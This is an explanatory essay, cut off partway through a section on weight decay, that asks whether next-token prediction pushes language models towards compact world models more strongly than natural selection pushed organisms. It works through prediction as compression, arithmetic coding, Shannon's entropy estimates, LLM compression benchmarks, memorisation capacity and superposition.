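# Next-token prediction as pressure to compress, compared with natural selection

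## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers train it on the same task. They run a very large amount of human writing through the network and adjust it so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that actually came next. This method is called next-token prediction, and the first and largest stage of training, which relies on it, is called pretraining. Models that began this way now answer questions, translate and write software, and it is not obvious why such a narrow task should lead to such broad abilities.

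One explanation, from information theory, is that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and that a short description of everything people write has to draw on the regularities of the world they write about. Some people go further and compare this training with natural selection, the other process known to have produced intelligence. They think next-token prediction pushes a network towards compact, general knowledge of the world harder than evolution ever pushed an organism.

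Advocates have mostly made this case in pieces, in talks, interviews and blog posts. Put together, it needs five premises:

1. **Predicting text is compressing it.** Any system that assigns good probabilities to the next piece of text can serve to store that text in fewer bits.
2. **Limited capacity turns that into compact internal representations.** A network that lacks the room to memorise its training text has to capture patterns that cover many passages at once.
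3. **Gradient descent delivers far more guidance per step than selection does.** Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts the network, and each adjustment draws on detailed information about the network's errors.
4. **Evolution's own bottleneck does not make up the difference.** A genome is tiny beside the brain it helps to build, which also forces economy. The comparison survives only if that limit did not push organisms at least as hard.
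5. **A compact enough account of human text is a general model of the world.** Otherwise the training might yield only a very good summary of how people write.

These claims can be accepted or rejected separately. Someone could think that language models form general models of the world and still believe that evolution applied the stronger pressure. Someone could also accept that gradient descent supplies far more guidance than evolution does, but doubt that this guidance pushes towards anything compact.

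### How a network learns to predict text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically on the order of 100,000 entries. The model is a network of simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, mostly the strengths of the connections between units. They start at random values, and almost all of the trained model's knowledge comes from how training changes them. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters and are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

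Training on that scale is possible because people don't have to label the text. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that a network learning to recognise birds needs people to label the pictures, whereas in a document the next word is already there. Training is also efficient because, as Raschka describes it, the network makes a prediction at every position in a passage in a single pass, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each prediction. A passage of a thousand tokens therefore gives the network about a thousand predictions to learn from.

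The grade is the loss, which is the average surprise of the actual tokens, measured in bits. If the model gave the token that came next a probability *p*, the surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits. In Patel's example, an untrained model given the prompt "The sky is" assigns "blue" a probability of 0.001 percent, so the surprise is 16.6 bits when "blue" comes next. It falls to 6.6 bits if training raises the probability to 1 percent, and to 1 bit at 50 percent. Training can't remove all surprise, because nobody can say how "Bob's favorite color is" should end without knowing Bob.

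To lower the loss, training needs to know which way to move each parameter. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

In practice, each step averages over a batch of many passages, since a change that helps on one may hurt on others. Hinton contrasts using the gradient with the obvious alternative of changing one connection slightly, running a few hundred examples, keeping the change if the results improve, and moving on to the next connection. He calls that "a kind of evolutionary learning algorithm", and it would work eventually. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, sends the error backwards through the network and finds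 the right direction to adjust every connection in one sweep. For a network with a billion connections, Hinton says this is a billion times faster.

### How selection changes a genome

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a long sequence built from four chemical letters, or bases. Two bits can specify any one of the four, so the roughly 3 billion bases of the human genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use that figure in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI, and note that much of the sequence is repetitive.

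Three processes change which genomes a population carries. Mutation changes the letters of a genome, mostly through copying errors, regardless of whether the change helps. Under selection, some variants tend to become more common because their carriers leave more offspring. An organism's fitness is its expected success at surviving and reproducing. Drift is change by chance. Some animals die in storms or happen to have many young for reasons unrelated to their genes, and each sexual parent passes on only a random half of its genome to each offspring. Drift eliminates most helpful mutations. A standard result of population genetics is that a new variant that gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring on average still disappears by chance about 98 percent of the time, even in a large population.

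Natural selection doesn't compute a gradient. A population is guided only by which of its members survive and breed. Natural selection is still closely related to gradient descent. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Jacob Buckman points out that under a handful of assumptions the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness, and that backpropagation is "simply a vastly more efficient strategy" for calculating the same kind of update.

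Selection edits genomes rather than brains, which complicates the comparison with pretraining. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes an outer algorithm (evolution) that edits the genome and an inner one (the brain) that processes the senses and controls the body. The brain also learns a great deal between birth and death, and almost none of that passes into the genome. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, writes that each inner learner starts from scratch, takes billions of steps for every one that evolution takes, and then ceases to exist. Gradient descent, by contrast, works directly on the parameters that do the predicting, and keeps them from one step to the next. It is therefore unclear whether pretraining is better compared to evolution or to a lifetime of learning, and much of the disagreement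 over the claim depends on the answer.

### Three quantities inside one phrase

People who make the comparison often use "optimisation pressure towards compression" to mean roughly how strongly a process pushes a system to be compact, but the phrase conflates three quantities.

The signal rate is the number of bits of guidance per update, example or generation. The surprise at each token sets the maximum rate for next-token prediction. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts this maximum at up to 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the rate for natural selection acting on our ancestors as "a handful" of bits per generation.

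The total information stored is the amount accumulated in the parameters or the genome by the end of the process. It depends on the signal rate, how long the process runs, and how much of the signal is retained.

The tightness of the bottleneck is how little room there is compared with what there is to store. Of the three, only tightness forces what gets through to be compact.

A training signal can be rich without creating pressure to compress. Suppose a program has to learn to multiply whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 possible questions, and after each one the trainer supplies the correct product. If the program starts with 10,000 equally likely answers, each correct product gives it about 13 bits of information. With a million bits of memory, the program can store every product in a table at 14 bits each, using 140,000 bits, and answer all 10,000 questions perfectly. It is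 under no pressure to find the rules of multiplication, and it can't use the table to answer 100 × 101 because the table has no entry for it.

Suppose the memory is cut to 5,000 bits and the signal stays as rich as before, with nothing else changed. The table no longer fits, but the products of single digits take only 700 bits, and a procedure for carrying fits in what remains. So a program that answers everything correctly must now contain something like the rule.

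One can also reduce the signal without changing the small memory. If the trainer says only "right" or "wrong" after each guess, an early verdict carries about 0.0015 bits on average, roughly nine thousand times less than the correct answer did. Learning would take far longer, but any program that succeeded would have to be just as compact. The amount stored can also vary independently. If the million-bit program stops after 50 questions, its table holds at most 700 bits, even though no bottleneck constrained it.

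The same gap between signal and bottleneck appears in real models. Oxford AIGI assumes that GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, has about a trillion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3 bits of storage per token, about the same as the signal. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, calculates 0.07 bits per token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Some of the difference arises because the GPT-4 estimate allows about 30 bits per parameter and the Llama estimate about 16. At 16 bits for both, GPT-4 still has about twenty times as much storage per token, though the two models had the same training task. With Patel's 2026 figures for frontier models, the ratio could be anywhere from several bits per token to well under one. Whether a language model faces a tight bottleneck therefore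 depends on the model and can't be determined from the training objective alone.

By contrast, the genome's 6 billion bits amount to less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Natural selection provided little signal, but the bottleneck between genome and brain was extremely tight. Showing that gradient descent receives more guidance therefore supports the third premise but doesn't bear on the fourth. Limited capacity may also not be the only source of pressure in a network, since even Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent has some bias towards simpler solutions.

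### Who holds what

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has done the most to make compression central to the subject. In a talk reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he used it to explain why learning from unlabelled data works at all. Hinton holds that predicting the next word really well forces a network to understand what people are saying, and that language models fit a great deal of experience into few connections, while brains have many connections and little experience. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, thinks that prediction builds a world model in both brains and networks, although he compares evolution to the AI companies' design work rather than to pretraining. *Convergence Towards World-Models* argues more generally that any selection pressure, whether from gradient descent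 or from evolution, drives a system to model its environment. That would support the fifth premise without favouring either process.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human, which supports the claim. But he and Soares also argue that gradient descent has a much wider bottleneck than natural selection and that natural selection favours simple solutions more strongly, which weakens the claim. *Why mesa-optimization is less likely under gradient descent* contradicts the claim almost word for word, saying that because gradient descent improves a network on single training examples, it exerts "much less pressure for generality than evolution does".

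Others question what is being compared. Patel thinks the genome is too small to hold anything like pretrained parameters, and that evolution instead found a good way of learning. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gets a network to a useful starting point. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning.

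The doubts about networks themselves do not depend on evolution. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes an addition to the usual training objective, on the ground that standard next-token prediction does not give the transformer, the network design behind most language models, a compact world model. The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, reverses the second premise. He suggests that brains generalise well because they have far more connections than they need, though he calls his proposal "unlikely".

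## Why predicting text well is the same as compressing it

Training lowers surprise, which is log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token with predicted probability *p*. A well-compressed file uses the same number of bits to store that token. Suppose a sender and a receiver share the same predictions and want a binary code for the next token. A code of *n* bits uses up 1/2ⁿ of all possible bit strings, because no other token's code may begin with the same *n* bits. Giving one token a shorter code therefore means giving others longer ones. The average length is smallest when each token's share of the bit strings equals its probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 then gets 1 bit, a token with a probability of 1/8 gets 3 bits, and in general the length is log₂(1/*p*). Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have a shorter average length.

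The formula assigns about 0.15 bits to a token with a probability of 0.9, but no code word is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from 1976, avoids this limit by encoding a whole text as a single number.

### Encoding four tokens

In this example, the text is "the cat sat down" and the vocabulary has eight tokens, in alphabetical order (a, cat, dog, down, on, sat, the, up). The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into eight slices, one per token, each as wide as that token's predicted probability. It keeps the slice for the first token in the text, gets new probabilities from the predictor, cuts that slice in proportion to them, and repeats this until the text ends. The table shows these steps with a good predictor, which has learned some English, and also gives the code lengths for a bad predictor, which assigns all eight tokens equal probability every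 time.

| Token | Good predictor | Bits | Interval kept | Bad predictor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 1/8 | 3 |
| cat | 1/4 | 2 | 0.41 to 0.535 | 1/8 | 3 |
| sat | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 to 0.5225 | 1/8 | 3 |
| down | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4625 to 0.49375 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Total | 1/32 | 5 | | 1/4,096 | 12 |

With the good predictor, the last interval is 1/32 wide, which is the product of the four probabilities. Any number inside it identifies the text. The encoder uses the shortest string of binary digits that stays inside the interval whatever digits follow. Here that is 011110, which covers the numbers from 0.46875 up to 0.484375, so the file takes 6 bits, against an ideal of 5. Some binary string always covers a range that fits inside the interval and is more than a quarter as wide, so the code is always less than two bits longer than the ideal, however long the text is.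 Rounding inside the computer adds a little more, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe as negligible for 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

The bad predictor needs 12 bits for the same text, and a predictor can do worse. If it put most of its probability on another token and gave "down" only 1/1,024, that one token would take 10 bits. If it gave "down" a probability of zero, the encoder would have no interval to keep.

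To decode, the receiver runs the same predictor, finds that the number falls in the slice for "the", writes down "the", and runs the predictor again to get the next set of slices. This works only if both sides compute exactly the same probabilities. Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* that the model, the tokenizer and the amount of context must all match.

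The probabilities of the tokens multiply, so the bits needed to encode them add up, and the length of the file is the average loss in bits times the number of tokens. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that the loss therefore shows how well a model compresses without anyone having to build the encoder. Delétang and colleagues conclude that developers already train language models on "a maximum-compression objective".

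A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it needs *n* extra bits to encode a possible continuation, it implicitly gives that continuation a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. Delétang and colleagues used this to make gzip, a common file compressor, generate text, sound and the missing halves of images. Its images were much noisier than a language model's, as expected from a worse predictor.

### Shannon's guessing game

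The idea is much older than language models of this kind. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) estimated how many bits of information a letter of English carries. With 26 letters and a space, the figure is 4.76 bits for someone who knows nothing about the language. Knowing the letter frequencies lowers it to 4.03, knowing the frequencies of letter pairs lowers it to 3.32, and knowing those of three-letter combinations lowers it to about 3.1. Tables of longer combinations weren't available, so Shannon used people, who implicitly know a great deal about the statistics of their language.

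In one of Shannon's experiments, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learned the right answer after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces correctly, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon then wrote the passage out again with a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each error. An "identical twin" of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the full text from this version, because a dash would confirm the twin's guess and a letter would correct it. The twin corresponds to the receiver's copy of the model.

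In a harder version, the person kept guessing each symbol until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Out of 102 symbols, 79 needed one guess and eight needed more than five. Shannon used the frequencies of these numbers to calculate lower and upper limits on the information per letter. When the guesser could see the 100 preceding letters, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error in these figures, which came from a hundred samples from one book. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later put the true value at 1.1 bits or less.

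### How well language models compress

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the equivalence on large models. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech, using arithmetic coding with several predictors. The largest predictor was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on websites, books and code. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, with and without the size of the compressor itself.

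| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, compressor included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla's result on text is less impressive than it looks, because its training data included Wikipedia and it may have memorized some of the passages. Memorization is a harder way to explain its results on images and speech, where it beat formats engineers had designed for those kinds of data, although it had been trained almost entirely on text. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it must have picked up the patterns of each 2,048-byte sample while processing it, and its compression did improve from the beginning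 of a sample to the end. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, showed that a model can compress text well without being able to do this for other data, since it more than doubled the size of the images and speech. It differed from Chinchilla in both size and variety of training text, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

The ranking reverses in the last column, which includes the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the data, so gzip would be far better for anyone who had to send the model along with the file. The model's size matters less as the data grow. Spread over 10 terabytes of text, the same 140 gigabytes would add only 1.4 percentage points. Each amount of data therefore has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bytes to the model than they remove from the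 compressed text. Delétang and colleagues found this turning point for small transformers on Wikipedia text, and it came at a larger model size for larger files.

The raw figures have kept improving since then. Researchers now usually report them in bits per byte of original text, because different models cut text into different tokens. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) call large next-token predictors by far the most effective text compressors. They cite 0.54 bits per byte for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3, on excerpts from a large, mixed text collection. Both figures are below Shannon's lower limit for a letter of English. This doesn't contradict Shannon, because the texts are different and the models can use much more than 100 letters of preceding text.

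Small models can also compress text well. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a language model of 135 million parameters with simple predictors that adapt to the file as they go, and compressed 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to 11.7 megabytes, or 0.94 bits per byte. But at two bytes per parameter, the language model alone would take up about 270 megabytes, nearly three times the size of the uncompressed file.

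Slow speed is the main obstacle to everyday use of language models as compressors. Adams and colleagues compressed data about sevenfold with a model of half a billion parameters, but reached at most 181 kilobytes per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. A gigabyte would take about an hour and a half at that rate. Compression can also be used to evaluate language models. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates them by how well they compress text relative to the computation they need.

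### Two ways of charging for the model

Whether Chinchilla is an excellent compressor or a terrible one depends on how one charges for what it knows. Statisticians have long faced a similar problem when choosing between simple and complicated explanations of the same data, and one answer is the principle of minimum description length. It recommends the model that gives the shortest total description:

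total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model

This is a two-part code. A complicated model is worth using only if it saves more bits on the data than its description takes up. The last column of the table above is the crudest form of two-part code, with every parameter written out in full.

That total is almost certainly too high. It depends on how one writes the model down, and a list of parameters is a wasteful way to do it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a list can greatly overstate the information in the weights, especially for a large network that has seen little data. For example, anyone with the same random number generator can reproduce a network's random starting values with almost no extra information. Ordinary file compression doesn't remove this waste. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip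 on the parameters of a small transformer, the file shrank by only 8 percent.

A prequential code transmits the text without transmitting the network's parameters. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first token using the untrained network's predictions, which are very poor, so the token takes many bits. Both sides then train their networks on that token. The sender encodes the second token with the slightly better network, both sides train again, and so on to the end. By then the receiver has the whole text and an exact copy of the trained network. The length of the code still includes what the network learned, because the early tokens took more bits than they would have with the trained network.

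Suppose a file can contain only the letters A and B. After seeing *n* letters, *k* of them As, a simple learner predicts another A with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the file is a thousand As, the first takes 1 bit to encode, the second 0.58 and the third 0.42, and the number keeps falling. The probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/1,001, so the whole file takes about 10 bits. A receiver who didn't know in advance that the file was all As needs roughly those 10 bits to find out.

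For large networks the difference can be very large, because the prequential code includes the training program, which is short, instead of the parameters. Delétang and colleagues didn't use it because the receiver would have to repeat the whole training run to read the file, which would have taken too much computation for their models. They cite earlier work by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier, who found that the prequential code compresses better when a network has many more parameters than it seems to need.

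### Reading the learned bits off the loss curve

The prequential code suggests a way to estimate how much a network has learned. On a graph of the loss on each new token against the number of tokens seen so far, the area under the curve is the total length of the code. If the sender and receiver had started with the fully trained network, each token would have taken only about as many bits as the final loss, and the total would have been the area of a rectangle with that height. The difference between the two areas is the number of bits the trained network would have saved, which is a rough estimate of how much information the weights gained in training.

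Loss curves often follow a power law, so the area has a simple formula. Suppose that after *d* tokens the loss is

*E* + (*d*/*D₀*)^(−*b*)

where *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of text would remove, *D₀* is a constant measured in tokens, and *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the loss falls. Over a run of *D* tokens, *E* adds the same amount to the curve and to the rectangle, so it cancels. What remains of the area under the curve is

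∫₀ᴰ (*u*/*D₀*)^(−*b*) d*u* = 1/(1 − *b*) × *D₀*^*b* × *D*^(1−*b*)

and what remains of the rectangle is

*D* × (*D*/*D₀*)^(−*b*) = *D₀*^*b* × *D*^(1−*b*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

information absorbed ≈ *b*/(1 − *b*) × *D₀*^*b* × *D*^(1−*b*)

If the loss is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, dividing by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts the result to bits.

As an invented example, let *b* be 1/2, *D₀* 100 million tokens and *D* 10 billion tokens, with the loss in bits. The loss ends 0.1 bits above its floor, and the formula gives a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Doubling that figure would take four times as much text, since the network learns less from each token than from the one before. Because *E* cancels, detail that no model could learn adds nothing to the estimate, even though it makes the file longer. The area is large only when the loss improves steadily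 over a long stretch of training. It is zero on random data, where the loss never falls, and small on very simple data, where the loss falls at once and then stays flat.

Finzi and colleagues, who derive the formula, use the area as one estimate of epiplexity, their measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They acknowledge two weaknesses in this method. It subtracts one code length from another, and each is only an upper limit on the shortest possible description, so the difference may not be an upper limit on anything. The method also implies at best that a short description of the network exists, but that description might take far too long to run.

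They also propose a stricter method in which a second network learns from text generated by the first, and the code's length counts only the difference between the two networks' predictions. The area under the loss curve is usually several times larger than this stricter figure, although both measures mostly give the same ranking of how much a network learns from different kinds of data. Part of the excess is probably due to inefficient learning, because a badly tuned training run that takes longer to reach the same final loss has a larger area even if the network learns no more. The formula is best treated as a rough estimate of scale that tends to be too high.

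### Why a good compressor has to find shared structure

The link between prediction and compression doesn't explain why compressing web pages should help a model with anything else. Sutskever addressed that question in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed as *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He began by pointing out that when people label the training examples, theory guarantees that a network with enough examples and a low training error will do well on new examples of the same kind. Training without labels has no such guarantee, because developers optimise an objective such as predicting the next word but care about how well the model does something else.

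His answer is a thought experiment about two files. *X* is a huge collection of unlabelled data, and *Y* is the data for a task that someone cares about. A good compressor that receives both files joined together should need no more bits than it would for the two separately, and if they have anything in common it should need fewer:

length(*X* and *Y* together) ≤ length(*X*) + length(*Y*)

The space saved depends on how much of the files' shared structure the compressor finds. Suppose *X* is a library of English books and *Y* is a set of their French translations. A compressor that had learned to translate could store *Y* in very little space by recording only the translation choices that the English doesn't determine.

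How much compressing *X* and *Y* together saves depends on the compressor. gzip finds repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes, so it saves nothing on the second of two identical copies of a long random file. Sutskever therefore considers the best possible compressor, which stores data as the shortest program that outputs them. The length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. This program is never longer than another compressor's output by more than the length of that compressor's code, because it could include that code. In Sutskever's terms, this leaves almost no room for regret, because if *X* contains anything that helps with *Y*, no other method could have got much more out of it. The argument doesn't guarantee that *X* contains anything useful for *Y*.

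No computer can run the ideal compressor, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. Sutskever connects this ideal to real networks by treating a neural network as a small computer and gradient descent as a search through the programs it can run. Larger networks can run more programs, so they should come closer to the ideal. This connection is the weakest step in his argument, and he admitted that one has to "squint hard enough" to see it. The inequality holds for the ideal compressor, up to a small allowance for joining the files, but whether gradient descent comes close to that ideal has to be tested.

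Sutskever's evidence came from images. In 2020 OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next pixel and tested whether a simple classifier could use their internal activity to recognise what the pictures showed. The better a network predicted pixels, the better the classifier did. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, the method came close to the best label-free methods of the time without matching them. Sutskever chose images partly because text models make a poor test. He conceded that one can explain what GPT models do without mentioning compression, by saying that they learn which text tends to follow which.

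### What the loss leaves out

Kolmogorov complexity includes the length of the whole program, with everything it has memorised, but the loss in ordinary next-token training leaves out the size of the network. Sutskever mentioned in passing that the sum of the losses gives the compressed length of the data, and that the length of the parameters has to be added to it.

If a network has memorised a book word for word, its loss on the book is close to zero, and arithmetic coding will shrink the book to almost nothing. But the receiver can recover the book only because their copy of the network already contains it, and the compressed size doesn't include the size of the network.

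Training on fresh text rules out that trick. During a single pass the network predicts each token before learning from it, so it can't do well just by having stored that token. Its losses then add up to the length of a prequential code, which a receiver could decode with nothing but the training program. In that sense even a very large network can compress its training text. But this length doesn't include the size of the finished network, so a network with ten times as many parameters would give a shorter code if it learned slightly faster.

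The loss also does not depend on how a network arrives at its predictions. In the earlier multiplication example, the table and the rule would have the same loss if they gave the same answers with the same confidence. The first premise is therefore correct, but it is about the code length of the text. Any pressure on the network to be compact must come from something else, such as a shortage of parameters or the way gradient descent searches.

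## What pushes a network towards compact representations

A training objective could, in theory, penalize the size of the network as well as its loss. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that transformers have objectives of this kind whose best solutions compress data to within a fixed amount of the ideal compressor. Developers don't train language models that way, which leaves two possible sources of pressure: the network's limited capacity and biases in the training method.

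### How much a parameter can hold

Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per token for Llama 3 is the size of the model's file (70 billion parameters × 16 bits = 1.12 trillion bits) divided by its 15 trillion training tokens. Patel compared this with the temporary memory the model builds for the text it is reading, which takes 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy replied that a model has only a "hazy recollection" of its training text, whereas the text in front of it is more like working memory.

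The file size is only an upper limit, because many of those bits may do nothing. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity directly by training networks on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits, and it contains no patterns that could be used to shorten it. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the strings using the network's predictions. Any saving had to come from information about those particular strings stored in the parameters.

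They then repeated this with larger and larger sets of strings. The networks memorised small sets completely, but the total number of bits memorised reached a ceiling that depended on the network's size. A network with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. Across networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the ceiling was about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the extra 16 bits stored almost nothing.

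At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama model can hold about 250 billion bits, or 0.017 bits per training token. The surprise at each token is about 3 bits for most of pretraining, so the model can hold less than 1 percent of that information.

The capacity figure varies between experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts it at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on earlier studies. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 in small transformers. The amount a network stores also depends heavily on repetition. In earlier experiments cited by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, networks stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Most passages in a pretraining corpus appear far less often than that, so too little repetition may limit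 what a language model memorises before its capacity does.

### What happens when the room runs out

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on web text with duplicates removed. To separate memory of a passage from general knowledge of language, they counted only the bits a network saved compared with a stronger reference model. As the training text grew, this memorisation rose and then fell. Loss on unseen text got worse as the data approached the network's capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a network that can't store passages one by one "is forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity".

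That is almost exactly the second premise, and these experiments are the most direct support for it. But they can't fully isolate the effect of capacity, because a larger set of text leaves the network less room per passage and also gives it more evidence about how language works, which alone would help it generalise.

Basareh and colleagues varied the structure of the data instead. They looked for the narrowest network that could learn a set of invented facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". Some sets contained only random facts, while others included facts that followed from the rest. For example, if *a* is the mother of *b* and *b* is a parent of *c*, then *a* is the grandmother of *c*. Narrower networks could learn the structured sets, so they must have used the rules to save space.

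This result depended on how well the networks were trained. When the experimenters tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured facts needed networks just as wide as the random facts did. The advantage appeared only after they also tuned weight decay and how the learning rate falls during training. Limited capacity makes it useful for a network to learn a rule, but gradient descent may still fail to find one.

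### Packing features into too few dimensions

A network can also run short of dimensions. Each layer represents a token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand in a large model, and the length of this list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions. Researchers often describe the list in terms of features, which are properties of the input, such as "written in French", that each have their own direction in the space of possible lists. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

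In the smallest case, two features share one number. Let *f* and *g* be the strengths of the two features, each zero or positive, and let the layer store

*h* = *f* − *g*

The next layer can recover *f* as *h* whenever *h* is positive, and *g* as −*h* whenever *h* is negative. This works perfectly if only one feature is present. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the layer loses both. But if each occurs independently in 1 percent of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000, so halving the number of dimensions causes few errors.

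*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn to represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare enough. It proposed that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which every feature would have its own neuron.

Superposition may also help explain why larger language models predict better. The squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so across *m* dimensions they average 1/*m*. For the same reason, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/*m*. If interference between features causes most of the avoidable loss, doubling the width *m* should halve that loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found this pattern in a toy model for a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of open language models, with about 100 million to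 70 billion parameters, the width-dependent part of the loss fell in proportion to 1/*m*^0.91, close to the predicted 1/*m*.

The match is suggestive, but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the comparison treats whole tokens as the features. It also covers only the model's last step, which turns internal activity into token predictions, and not the earlier layers.

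Superposition makes storage compact, but one neuron may respond to several unrelated properties, and an attempt to read one feature picks up traces of others. Mixed neurons don't prove that a network has too few dimensions for its features. Shi and colleagues describe networks that had room for every feature but still mixed some of them because of their random starting values.

Superposition also saves dimensions rather than parameters. A layer of width *m* can represent a number of rare features that grows exponentially with *m*, but computing new features from them, such as whether two particular features are both present, requires a much larger network. According to a result by Adler and Shavit that Shi and colleagues review, a network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute at most about *m*² such combinations if it must be able to handle any choice of them, which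 is roughly its number of parameters. The features held in superposition could be general concepts, but they could also be odd details from particular web pages.

### Biases in the training method

A network with plenty of room may still end up with a simple solution if simple solutions are easier to reach. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) bases an argument of this kind on the fact that many settings of the parameters compute the same function. Suppose a function requires 10 bits of the parameters to have particular values and works whatever the others are. One random setting in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, will compute it. If a function pins down 100 bits, only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ will. In general, the probability that a random setting computes a function *f* is at most about

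2^(−*a* *K*(*f*) − *b*)

where *K*(*f*) is the approximate length of the function's shortest description, and *a* and *b* are constants that don't depend on *f*. A similar bias exists in how some genomes map to physical traits.

This theory shows what form a bias would take, but doesn't prove that a particular network is biased. The paper argues that deep networks meet the theory's conditions. The formula also describes parameters drawn at random, whereas gradient descent follows a slope from one starting point. Simple functions take up more of the parameter space, so gradient descent may well reach them more often, but the formula alone can't establish that.

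Weight decay is a more deliberate influence. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × (gradient + decay × old parameter)

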